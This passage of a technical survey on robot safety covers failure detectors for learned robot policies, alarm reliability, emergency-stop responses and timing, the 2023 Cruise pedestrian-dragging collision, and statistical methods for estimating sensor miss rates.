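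A detector that relies on the policy's activations and plans can also miss failures that occur because the policy misinterprets its task. If the VLA mistakes a green tote for the blue one in its instruction, its activations and plans may look like those of a successful delivery of a green tote. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the policy ignores its instruction or confidently stops. Wrong-object failures can be common, accounting for 37% of failures in the largest dataset that Podolinsky and colleagues used to test VLA-TuG, a probe they published in November 2026.

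### VLA-TuG and early detection

Many evaluations credit a detector for an alarm raised after the failure. VLA-TuG's evaluation counts a detection as early only if the alarm comes no later than the start of the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues define that start as when the mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, when a human operator would take over.

They recorded 3,180 simulated rollouts of two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, and another 399 of GR00T on a real arm. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the time and type of each failure from the videos, for about one cent per failure. The failure times are therefore a model's estimates, but moving them one or two seconds later did not change the ranking of the detectors on the main simulated benchmark. On the real robot, where VLA-TuG's lead was tiny, a one-second shift put SAFE ahead.

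The probe averages the activations for each of the two cameras and for the instruction, and passes the three averages to an LSTM. The probe outputs a failure score and a prediction of which of ten types of failure is coming. Training treats every step before the failure as a warning example and leaves out the steps after it, so that the detector learns to recognize what leads to a dropped tote rather than the dropped tote itself.

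Podolinsky and colleagues tested this idea by changing only the labels. On the main benchmark, the alternative labels lowered the early-detection score by 24–50% on average, and the worst were those that included the time after the failure. Labelling only the last 2.4 seconds before the failure also did worse than labelling everything before it. That is surprising if, as Ma and colleagues argue, the normal early steps of a failed rollout are mostly noise. The two papers use different criteria, however. FailureSpot is meant to locate the moment of failure, while VLA-TuG gets no credit for an alarm even slightly after it, which favours a detector that raises alarms early.

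The early-detection score is the share of failures detected early, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that picked rollouts at random and raised the alarm at their first step would score 20%. The table compares VLA-TuG with both versions of SAFE, with GR00T as the policy throughout.

| Test tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE (LSTM) | SAFE (summing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, range over three sets of tests | 67.0–67.9% | 62.5–64.7% | 53.7–59.3% |
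| New tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% | 42.3% |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47.0% | 41.2% | 46.2% |
| New skills, such as pushing a button for the first time | 39.0% | 30.1% | 23.5% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| Real robot, new tasks | 25.8% | 25.1% | 20.2% |

VLA-TuG has a clear advantage on new skills, though results varied a lot between skills. It has no advantage on ordinary new tasks, and every detector performed close to random guessing on the real robot's new tasks. All three detectors perform much worse on tasks they have not seen. Good scores on familiar tasks can therefore be misleading. In the new-skills tests, a simpler detector based on Mahalanobis distance beat VLA-TuG on familiar tasks with 71.2%, but scored only 15.9% on the new skills.

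The probe takes about 0.1 milliseconds on a graphics processor, but the policy produced new activations only every 0.4 seconds on the main benchmark. The probe is poor at identifying the type of failure on new tasks. Its accuracy, averaged over the failure types, was 20–26%, compared with 14% for always naming the most common type.

### What the calibration guarantees

Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to limit false alarms and missed or late detections simultaneously, with 90% confidence. They did 14 runs, each with a different split of the data, and tried seven limits on false alarms. For each limit, they report the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half the runs.

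| Limit on false alarms | Early-detection target | Runs certified | False-alarm limit held on unseen tasks | Early-detection target held on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
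| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On familiar tasks, every certified run met both the false-alarm limit and the early-detection target. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee does not apply, 40–86% of certified runs met the false-alarm limit and 57–90% met the early-detection target. Each percentage comes from only seven to ten runs, some of which shared the same unseen tasks.

Except at the 10% limit, the method declined to certify 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. We can learn little about the detector from that count, because Podolinsky and colleagues chose the targets so that at least half the runs would pass. The targets are more informative. With false alarms limited to 20% of successful attempts, the method could guarantee early detection of only 35% of failures. The actual rate on familiar tasks was 58%, but a safety case that relied on the guarantee would have to assume that 65% of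 failures get no early alarm.

### How often is an alarm real?

Operators who receive an alarm want to know how likely it is that the robot is really failing. That depends on how common failures are as well as on the detector:

chance that an alarm is real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

p is the share of attempts that fail, D is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and F is the share of successes that trigger one. The table uses 10,000 attempts and one pair of certified targets, 35% for D and 20% for F. It compares a failure rate of 58%, from VLA-TuG's main benchmark, with one of 1%, which is closer to what a warehouse would tolerate.

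| | Common failure (58%) | Rare failure (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 5,800 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 2,030 | 35 |
| Successful attempts | 4,200 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 840 | 1,980 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 71% | 1.7% |

About seven in ten of the same detector's alarms are correct when failures are common, but only about one in 58 is correct when failures are rare. VLA-TuG achieved better rates on familiar tasks (58% for D and 10% for F), but even with these rates, only about 5% of alarms would be correct when failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues report that at least 58–71% of alarms are real, depending on the targets, but their policies fail more than half the time.

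At a 1% failure rate, with D still at 35%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.35% for half the alarms to be real. Certifying that rate with 90% confidence would take about 650 successful calibration rollouts with no false alarms. The calibration sets for VLA-TuG's 14 runs had 66 to 90 successes each. A failure detector therefore has to improve as the policy does, or staff will learn to ignore it.

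### Task failure and physical danger

VLA-TuG's ten types of failure include choosing the wrong object, missing a grasp, dropping something and getting stuck, but not hitting a person. On the real arm, 57% of the failures were failed grasps. Even if a detector predicts these failures very well, that is not evidence that people near the robot are safe.

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 10,000 trips. It fails to deliver the tote on 200 of them and comes dangerously close to someone on 40, including 30 on which it delivers the tote. A perfect detector of task failure would raise an alarm on the 200 failed trips and no others, so it would miss at least 30 of the 40 dangerous trips, or at least 75% of the cases of the hazard that matters most.

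Training can make this worse, because SAFE and VLA-TuG both treat every step of a successful rollout as normal behaviour. If the robot brushes past a worker and then puts the tote on the right cart, the detector learns not to flag such contact. Conversely, many task failures are harmless, as when a gripper closes on air above an empty shelf.

VLA-TuG counts an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment the mistake becomes apparent, so an "early" alarm may also be too late to protect anyone. Seligmann and colleagues state that VLA-FAIL offers no formal safety guarantee and cannot be the only safeguard for robots working around people.

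Some researchers try to predict danger directly. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, 2026) tested three families of vision-language models on warning of unsafe situations before they arose, using video and motion data from three robot navigation studies. The best set-up depended on whether the priority was judging the current state accurately, reporting reliable confidence or warning in time, so a model chosen for its accuracy may not give the earliest warning.

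To turn a probe like SAFE into a danger detector, developers would need rollouts labelled by whether the robot crossed a safety boundary, including rollouts in which it completed the task. They would then have to measure the detector's misses against those labels. Until then, they should rely on the warehouse robot's distance and force monitors to protect people, and can use the failure detector to interrupt attempts that are likely to waste time or damage goods.

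## The response and how it is tested

An alarm protects people only if the robot then responds correctly and in time. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, no response is safe in every state. Engineers therefore have to choose a response for each state the robot may be in and test it as carefully as the alarm.

### Responses and safe states

A response should bring the robot to a safe state, where it can remain without harming anyone until help arrives. For the warehouse robot, this usually means standing still with the brakes on and the tote on a surface. For a drone, it means resting on the ground. Reaching a safe state may require motors, sensors and balance control, so the robot cannot always switch itself off. The examples in the table are illustrative.

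| Response | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A person is two metres away and the scanner is working | The scanner has failed and the robot is moving blind |
| Hold position with the motors on | The arm is holding a tote above an empty table | The arm is pressing someone's hand against a rack |
| Stop and cut the power | The base is on a level floor and its brakes engage without power | A legged robot is standing, or a drone is in the air |
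| Retreat | The gripper has touched someone and the way back is clear | Someone's sleeve is caught in the gripper |
| Switch to a backup controller | The policy is failing but the sensors work | Both controllers rely on the same broken scanner |
| Call a person | The robot is parked and does not recognise a tote | The robot will hit someone in half a second |

Stopping a legged robot can make it fall. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two stop commands for the four-legged robot Spot. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other makes Spot try to stop and sit down before cutting power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends the second where possible, because Spot drops if it suddenly loses power. But sitting down takes time and needs working motors, so an immediate cut may be better if a motor is out of control or someone's hand is under the body.

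A held load creates a similar dilemma. If the warehouse robot's gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power drops the ten-kilogram tote, which lands at about 5.4 metres per second after falling 1.5 metres. A spring can keep the gripper closed without power, but it also traps any fingers caught inside, so the gripper would need a manual release.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes two Amazon delivery drones that crashed within minutes of each other in December 2024 after their software shut down the propellers at heights of 66 and 56 metres. Faulty lidar readings had caused the software to register a landing. A software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and the model lacked a backup sensor that its predecessor had. Shutting down the propellers is the right response on the ground. The fault was in how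 the drones detected a landing, so a test of the shutdown command alone would not have revealed it.

### The time budget

The system must sense, compute, decide, communicate and physically stop the robot before harm occurs. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a stationary person, and the distance alarm is set at 1.3 metres. With a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.75 metres to brake. If it must stop at least 10 centimetres short of the person, it can travel another 0.45 metres before the brakes take hold. Sensing, computing, deciding and communicating must therefore take no more than 0.30 seconds in total.

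| Step before braking | Typical delay | Slow case | Cause of the slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: wait for the next scan | 17 ms | 33 ms | The robot crosses the 1.3-metre line just after a scan |
| Computing: find the nearest object | 10 ms | 45 ms | The VLA is using the same processor |
| Deciding: choose a response | 3 ms | 12 ms | Several alarms arrive together |
| Communicating: deliver the brake command | 5 ms | 130 ms | The first message gets lost |
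| Starting the brakes | 60 ms | 90 ms | The brakes are worn |
| Total | 95 ms | 310 ms | |

With typical delays, the robot stops 41 centimetres from the person. In the slow case, it stops 8.5 centimetres away, which is too close. If the worn brakes also slow it at only 1.2 metres per second squared, the robot hits the person at about half a metre per second. Even in the slow case, the first three steps take 90 milliseconds, so the monitor issues its command within the earlier specification's limit of 100 milliseconds. A test of the monitor alone would therefore not show that the robot stops too late.

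This problem barely changes the average delay. If one alarm in 1,000 took 310 milliseconds and all the others took 95, the average would still be about 95. In the earlier shared-aisle example, 1,000 trips produced 84 alarms. At that rate, a fleet that makes 8,000 trips a day would have 672 alarms a day, including a slow one about every day and a half. An overheated computer can also delay computing, deciding and communicating at the same time.

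*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore calls for analysis of the whole path from sensor to actuator, including the slowest cases. A data sheet may give the scan rate, but most of the other delays depend on the installed system, so engineers have to measure them there. They have to measure the computing delay while the VLA is running, the network delay with the whole fleet connected, and the braking with the heaviest tote and a nearly empty battery. Stopping distance also depends on the floor. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of a four-legged robot to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and warns that it can be longer on slopes.

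A high-speed camera that films both the obstacle and the wheels can measure the total delay on one clock. The robot's own logs are not enough, because its computers' clocks may not be synchronized and a log entry for a brake command does not show when the wheels stopped.

Rare delays take many trials to find. If 299 independent stops are all on time, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops are late under those conditions. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 are late would take about 3,000 trials, again with no late stops. Engineers can test more efficiently by deliberately creating the slow conditions, for example by loading the processor and dropping messages, and checking that the robot still stops in time.

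### Testing one boundary

A test programme for the robot's distance to people could have six steps:

1. **Stage the hazard or inject the fault.** A tester pulls a leg-shaped target out from behind a rack while the robot approaches at full speed with a full load. In other trials, the tester freezes the scan or delays it.
2. **Check the alarm.** The distance monitor should raise it. If the robot stops only because its bumper touched the target, the distance monitor has failed the test.
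3. **Check the chosen response.** The robot should brake rather than steer around the target. The tester repeats the trial with the arm raised and with the gripper already touching the target, since these states may need different responses.
4. **Time the response.** The measurement runs from the target's appearance to a complete standstill.
5. **Check the final state.** The tester keeps watching for at least a minute to confirm that the brakes hold, the tote is secure and the robot does not set off again.
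6. **Test recovery.** The tester tries to restart the robot with the target still in the way, then clears the path and tries again with and without authorisation.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other faults to inject, including sensor bias, weakened actuators, low power and overheating. The tests should also cover the loss of the safety equipment itself:

| Loss | How to cause it | Correct result |
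|---|---|---|
| Network | Switch off the wireless access point during a trip | The robot can still brake for people, and it stops at a safe place to wait |
| Monitor software | Kill the program in one trial and freeze it in another | The base brakes within 100 ms of the first missed report |
| Monitor's power | Disconnect its supply while the robot is moving | The brakes engage without a command |
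| Main power | Disconnect the battery with a tote raised | Spring-applied brakes hold the base and arm, and the gripper stays closed |

Killing the monitor and freezing it are separate tests because a frozen program may leave its last "safe" message in place. Spot's software stop guards against this with a timer that regular check-ins must reset. A check-in resets the timer only if it correctly answers a new number sent by the robot. According to Boston Dynamics, Spot turns off its motors if the check-ins stop.

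This protection depends on the settings. Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, for one type of check-in, and newer software versions can run Spot without the service. Testers therefore need to use the deployed robot's settings. Husarion, which makes wheeled robots, tells users to trigger and reset the emergency stop before they have to rely on it.

A lost connection may call for several responses in turn. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, Spot records the event after 10 seconds without contact, starts to return after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. A tester should check what happens if Spot is still on a staircase at 25 seconds. The warehouse robot can travel 15 metres in 10 seconds, so these delays are far too long for preventing collisions. Braking for people must therefore work on the robot itself,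 without a network.

### Recovery and restart

Clearing an alarm should not make a robot move. On the Spot robot, withdrawing the stop command permits motor power but does not turn it on. No one can turn it on until every device the operator has registered for check-ins is in contact and has withdrawn its own stop command.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires that a robot resume its task only after someone or something has resolved the problem and the robot has received renewed authority to continue. It also recommends a limit on automatic recovery attempts. The warehouse robot might resume by itself after one brief stop for a passer-by, but wait for the shift lead after a third stop in the same aisle. After any contact with a person, a trained worker should inspect the scene before the robot resumes.

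If a robot stops partway through a chunk of actions from a learned policy, the remaining actions are based on an image from before the stop, so the robot should discard them and query the policy again. A tester can check this by moving the tote during the stop and watching whether the arm then reaches for the tote's old position.

According to the same survey, a robot handing control to a person should communicate its current state, the hazard, the active task, the available actions and the time left. The record should also show whether the person accepted control. Otherwise the person may assume the robot is still handling the problem while the robot waits for them to act.

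### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, run by the company Cruise. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a technical analysis Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Parts of the analysis are redacted by Cruise, but the timeline is detailed enough to distinguish detection, classification and response.

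| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 30 km/h and registers a collision |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
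| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The car tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, and then only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in its lane. Exponent calculated that to avoid her completely, the car would have had to request braking by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car requested braking 0.53 seconds after that moment.

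The car would have had more time to respond if it had reacted to earlier signs. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths the car predicted for the pedestrian and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either would enter the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent concludes that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds.

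The car did detect its own collision with her, so what followed was not a missed detection.

The collision system classified the impact as coming from the side. It located impacts using tracking data from just before contact, when the relevant lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. According to Exponent, the car's failure to recognise her consistently as a pedestrian made no difference here, because the system treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

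After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, its rules called for a less severe response: pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map made it reject the location, so it drove forward, reaching about 12 km/h.

Exponent identifies the misclassification as the root cause. Koopman also criticises the response, because the car moved off after hitting something that its software had treated as a possible person. He argues that it should have waited for remote staff, and that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone underneath. His argument is persuasive, because sensors are especially unreliable around and under a car after an impact. Waiting does block traffic, for which Cruise had already faced heavy criticism, and it could be dangerous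 on a railway crossing. On an ordinary city street, however, preventing such an injury matters much more than keeping a lane clear.

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state. Despite the name, the risk in that state is not necessarily as low as possible, as Koopman notes, and in this case the car was safer where it first stopped.

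Calling a person did not help either. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. They could have prevented the dragging only if the car had stayed still until they answered. A monitor for another kind of fault ended the dragging when it detected that the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. Without that monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. After the detection, the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that this stopping mode slows the car gradually.

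Injecting ordinary faults might not have exposed the problem, since Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the collision. Testers would have had to stage the hazard, with a dummy lying low in front of the car and largely hidden from the lidar. They would also have had to continue the test after the first stop, because a test that ended 1.78 seconds after impact would have recorded a successful emergency stop.

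Ordinary driving was also unlikely to reveal the problem in time. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5% to 39%.

Restarting a whole fleet also requires permission. Cruise kept its driverless cars in service after the collision. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) halted its driverless service in the state on 24 October, on the grounds that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement. Cruise's investigators concluded that the company had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but that connection problems probably interfered and its staff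 did not point out the dragging. To resume service, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies.

Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet two days later and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary after its first stop. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before restarting. Cruise had ceased business operations by the time NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, closed its investigation, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

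## Measuring the miss rate of each sensing channel

Even a well-tested response does nothing if no alarm triggers it, so engineers need a miss rate for each sensing channel. A channel is one sensor and the processing that turns its data into reported detections. On the warehouse robot, the laser scanner is one channel, and a camera with a person detector would be another.

### Which cases to count

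To be useful, a miss rate such as "the camera misses 2% of people" must specify which people, in which conditions and by what deadline. For the warehouse robot, one test case could be an adult who steps out from behind a rack while the robot approaches at up to 1.5 metres per second, in light of at least 300 lux. The camera channel passes if it reports the person within 100 milliseconds.

A detector can find the person in most frames and still miss the deadline. Suppose the camera records 30 frames in the second after the person appears, and the detector finds the person in all but the first three. Its miss rate per frame is 10%, but it has missed the case because those three frames took up the whole 100 milliseconds before the deadline.

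A miss rate counts only hazardous cases, so ten thousand trips through an empty hall don't measure how well a channel detects people. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to simulated robot arms by dividing the number of safety violations by the number of "triggered events", such as a grasp beginning or an object being released. Without this step, a policy that gets stuck early would look safe because it never picks anything up. The step also changes which problems look worst. In one set of kitchen tasks, collisions were the most common violation, but unstable releases, which had far fewer chances to occur, were about as likely per opportunity.

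### Testing one channel at a time

When a robot uses several sensing channels, its behaviour doesn't show which of them detected the hazard. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) measured how much three cars slowed when driven towards a mannequin on a crosswalk. All three had cameras and two also had radar. When a car failed to brake, the cause could have been the camera, the radar or the software that combines them. To measure a miss rate for each channel, engineers should record its output before the robot combines it with anything else.

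The table gives an illustrative test plan for the warehouse robot's camera channel.

| Factor | Levels to test | Possible cause of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 2,000, 300 and 50 lux; low sun through the loading door | Poor contrast or glare |
| Distance | 0.5, 1.3, 2 and 4 m | Too few pixels, or a body that fills the image |
| Material | Pale trousers, black trousers, reflective strips, clear plastic sheeting | Clothing that blends into the floor or breaks up the outline of a body |
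| Occlusion | Fully visible, half hidden by a pallet, only a foot visible | Parts that the detector needs are out of sight |

Each sensing channel needs its own miss-rate test. Chandra and colleagues observed that reflective and translucent materials caused glare and blur in their wheelchair's camera images, while the lidar still registered nearby objects. Their observation suggests which materials to test, but they did not measure how often either sensor missed something.

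Tests should include distances beyond the one the robot needs, to show where detection starts to fail. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot that uses lidar to detect reflective safety vests. The paper first calculates that a vest more than 3.6 metres away might fall between two neighbouring laser beams, and in tests the detection rate did start to drop at about that distance. The robot needs at most 1.4 metres to stop, so it has a good margin for people who wear a vest, face the lidar and are not partly hidden.

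The plan above has 192 combinations. At 300 trials each and two minutes per trial, testing them all would take 1,920 hours. It is faster to run five trials of each combination, 960 in total, and then concentrate on the weak ones. Five trials have an 83% chance of producing at least one miss if a combination's miss rate is 30%, but only a 23% chance if the rate is 5%, so this screening reliably finds only severe weaknesses. Engineers should then measure the weak combinations with new trials, because some will have looked weak by chance.

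Testers also need to know what was there, from a source that does not share the channel's errors. In a staged trial, they can mark the mannequin's position on the floor and use a light gate to record when it appears. On the road, they can film from above, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites work that used drones as reference sensors. Labelling the tested camera's own images is a poor substitute, because an annotator will not mark a person in black who is invisible in a dark image, and the miss will not be counted. Errors in the reference also limit the precision of the test, so a reference that is wrong in 1% of trials cannot establish a miss rate of 0.1%.

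### Staged hazards, injected faults, simulation and field logs

| Source of cases | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged hazards | Real sensors, with the truth known in advance | Few trials, and only hazards that testers think of |
| Injected faults | Rare problems such as blur, noise or frozen images | Gives a miss rate for each fault, but not how often the fault occurs |
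| Simulation | Thousands of cases with exact positions | The simulated sensor may be too good, or wrong in other ways |
| Field logs | Real conditions in their real proportions | Nobody knows how many hazards the channel missed |

Engineers can combine field logs with staged trials, for example by using the logs to find how often a hall is dim and the trials to find how often a sensing channel misses people in dim light. Simulation can suggest which combinations of conditions to stage, but a simulated miss rate is weak evidence about a real channel until staged trials have produced similar results.

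Kidd and Spivey point out that testing organisations use standardised mannequins, which may encourage manufacturers to design detectors that work better on those mannequins than on people. They recommend varying the mannequins' clothing.

### How many trials are enough?

The rule for braking trials also applies to misses: if a channel detects all of 300 staged hazards, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is no more than about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of such a perfect score would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For *n* independent trials without a miss, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives the upper limit as

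1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the limit on the miss rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. For software, the paper proposes proving mathematically that most inputs cannot cause a failure and testing only the rest. Nobody can write such a proof for a camera that has to detect a person, so staged trials cannot support claims of extremely low miss rates.

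Now suppose the channel misses two of the 300 hazards. The observed rate is 0.67%, but the true rate could be higher. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the standard calculation, the Clopper–Pearson limit, for failures of learned policies. It finds the rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸ = 0.05

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two misses. The solution is *p* ≈ 2.1%, so two misses double the upper limit. The engineers would have needed about 630 trials to bring the limit back to 1% with two misses.

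Testers who keep running trials until the limit on the miss rate looks good enough have many chances to stop at a lucky moment. They should fix the number of trials beforehand or use a method that allows for repeated looks at the data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses such a method, and its calculation suggests that the method requires only modestly more runs.

All these limits assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 arrangements of the aisle, each repeated ten times. If the repeats always give the same result, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the upper limit on the miss rate with no misses observed is 9.5% instead of 1%.

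### When a good average hides a bad condition

Suppose the channel misses three of 300 hazards, and all three misses happen when someone wears dark trousers in dim light.

| Condition | Trials | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light and dark trousers | 30 | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| All other conditions | 270 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |
| Overall | 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |

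On a night shift whose uniform includes dark trousers, the miss rate could be 10% or even 24%, rather than 1%. A safety case should therefore report the miss rate for each important condition separately instead of relying on the overall figure. Ferreira and colleagues similarly recommend testing monitors of learned perception against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect one type of problem well and another badly.

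Kidd and Spivey tested the mannequin in black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, and black clothes with reflective strips at the joints, under three levels of street lighting. The strips make a walking person easier for drivers to recognise at night. The Mazda reduced its speed by 41% on average. It slowed down for plain black clothes but never for the strips. The Honda did not slow down for the strips or the jacket. The Subaru hit the mannequin once in 53 trials, and the mannequin was wearing the strips in that trial.

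Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have looked like separate pieces instead of one human form. That matters for a warehouse, where staff often wear reflective strips, but not every safety vest may have the same effect, because Kidd and Spivey tested strips on black clothing and road workers usually wear them on bright fluorescent material.

The average over all trials also depends partly on the test procedure. Kidd and Spivey ran up to three trials per condition and stopped early when a car clearly did or did not respond. Cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 trials, but this is a poor estimate of how often they would hit pedestrians at night, because the trials do not reflect how common each condition is. Even if the Subaru's trials had been a random sample, one collision in 53 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 9%.

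A monitor's training data can also be divided by condition. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, group driving images by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and calculate an error rate for each group. They add a margin for sampling error of

v√(r(1 − r)/n)

where *r* is the observed error rate, *n* is the number of images in the group and *v* depends on the chosen confidence level. For three misses in 30 trials, with *v* = 1.645, the margin is 9 percentage points, which gives an upper limit of 19% instead of the exact 24%. With no misses in 30 trials, the margin is zero, as though the channel were perfect, while the exact limit is 9.5%. *Physical AI* recommends exact limits when rates are close to 0 or 1, as a good channel's miss rate should be.

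### Estimating misses in the field

A false alarm leaves a record that someone can investigate, but a miss usually does not. If a robot's camera fails to detect a person, the detection log looks the same as it would for an empty aisle. Ecologists searching for a rare animal have a similar problem. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of solar-panel registers, borrows their rule that failing to observe a species at a site does not show that it is absent.

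Collisions and complaints reveal a few misses. Reviewers can find others by watching randomly chosen trips recorded by a separate camera, but this is slow. In the earlier shared-aisle example, the monitor missed four hazards in 1,000 trips, so reviewers would have to watch about 250 trips to find each miss.

Miss rates are easier to estimate when two channels watch the same area. Suppose that over a month the scanner detects 90 hazards and the camera detects 80, including 72 that the scanner also detected. The scanner therefore detected 90% of the camera's hazards. If it also detects 90% of all hazards, its 90 detections imply a total of 100. Together the channels detected 90 + 80 − 72 = 98, so about two hazards went undetected.

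| | Camera detects | Camera misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner detects | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Scanner misses | 8 | 2 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The estimated miss rates are therefore 10% for the scanner and 20% for the camera. This is the Lincoln–Petersen method, originally a way to count wild animals by catching, marking and recapturing them:

total = (detected by A × detected by B) / detected by both

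The formula is unstable with small counts and divides by zero when there is no overlap. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which applies the method to astronomy, describes a correction by Chapman. The correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 99.97, which is almost the same as the uncorrected estimate.

The method assumes that the channels miss hazards independently and that every hazard is equally easy to detect. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which applies the method to two people searching for the same papers, warns against assuming equal difficulty. Suppose there were actually 120 hazards, including 20 people hidden behind racks where neither channel could detect them. The counts would still be 90, 80 and 72, and the estimate would still be 100, but the true miss rates would be 25% for the scanner and 33% for the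 camera, and 22 hazards would have escaped both channels instead of two.

The estimate is too low whenever the same conditions tend to make both channels miss. Nobody can check for this from the two sets of detections, because neither set includes the events that both channels missed. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes that independence is often doubtful in disease registers too. Sensors on one robot share the same view, dust and darkness, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

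Other errors make the estimate too high. If ten of the scanner's 90 detections were reflections that the camera did not report, the scanner detected only 80 hazards, and the estimated total falls from 100 to 89. The estimate can also be too high when the channels complement each other, so that the hazards one misses are especially easy for the other to detect. Engineers therefore have to review detections that only one channel reported and check that they have matched the two channels' records correctly.

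A system can also compare its channels continuously. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) calculates how often one roadside sensor fails to report objects that sensors with overlapping coverage report. When dirt covered a sensor, its miss ratio rose, but when one component's tracking threshold was set wrongly, the ratio rose for the other sensors that overlapped with it. So a rising miss ratio is good evidence that the channels disagree, but not of which channel is at fault.

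### Three signals and no known truth

With three signals, researchers can estimate false alarms as well as misses. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silence Is Not Assurance* for lane-keeping systems, which show drivers whether the car currently detects the lane markings. They analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers, taken from a collection of drives in which lane keeping was difficult.

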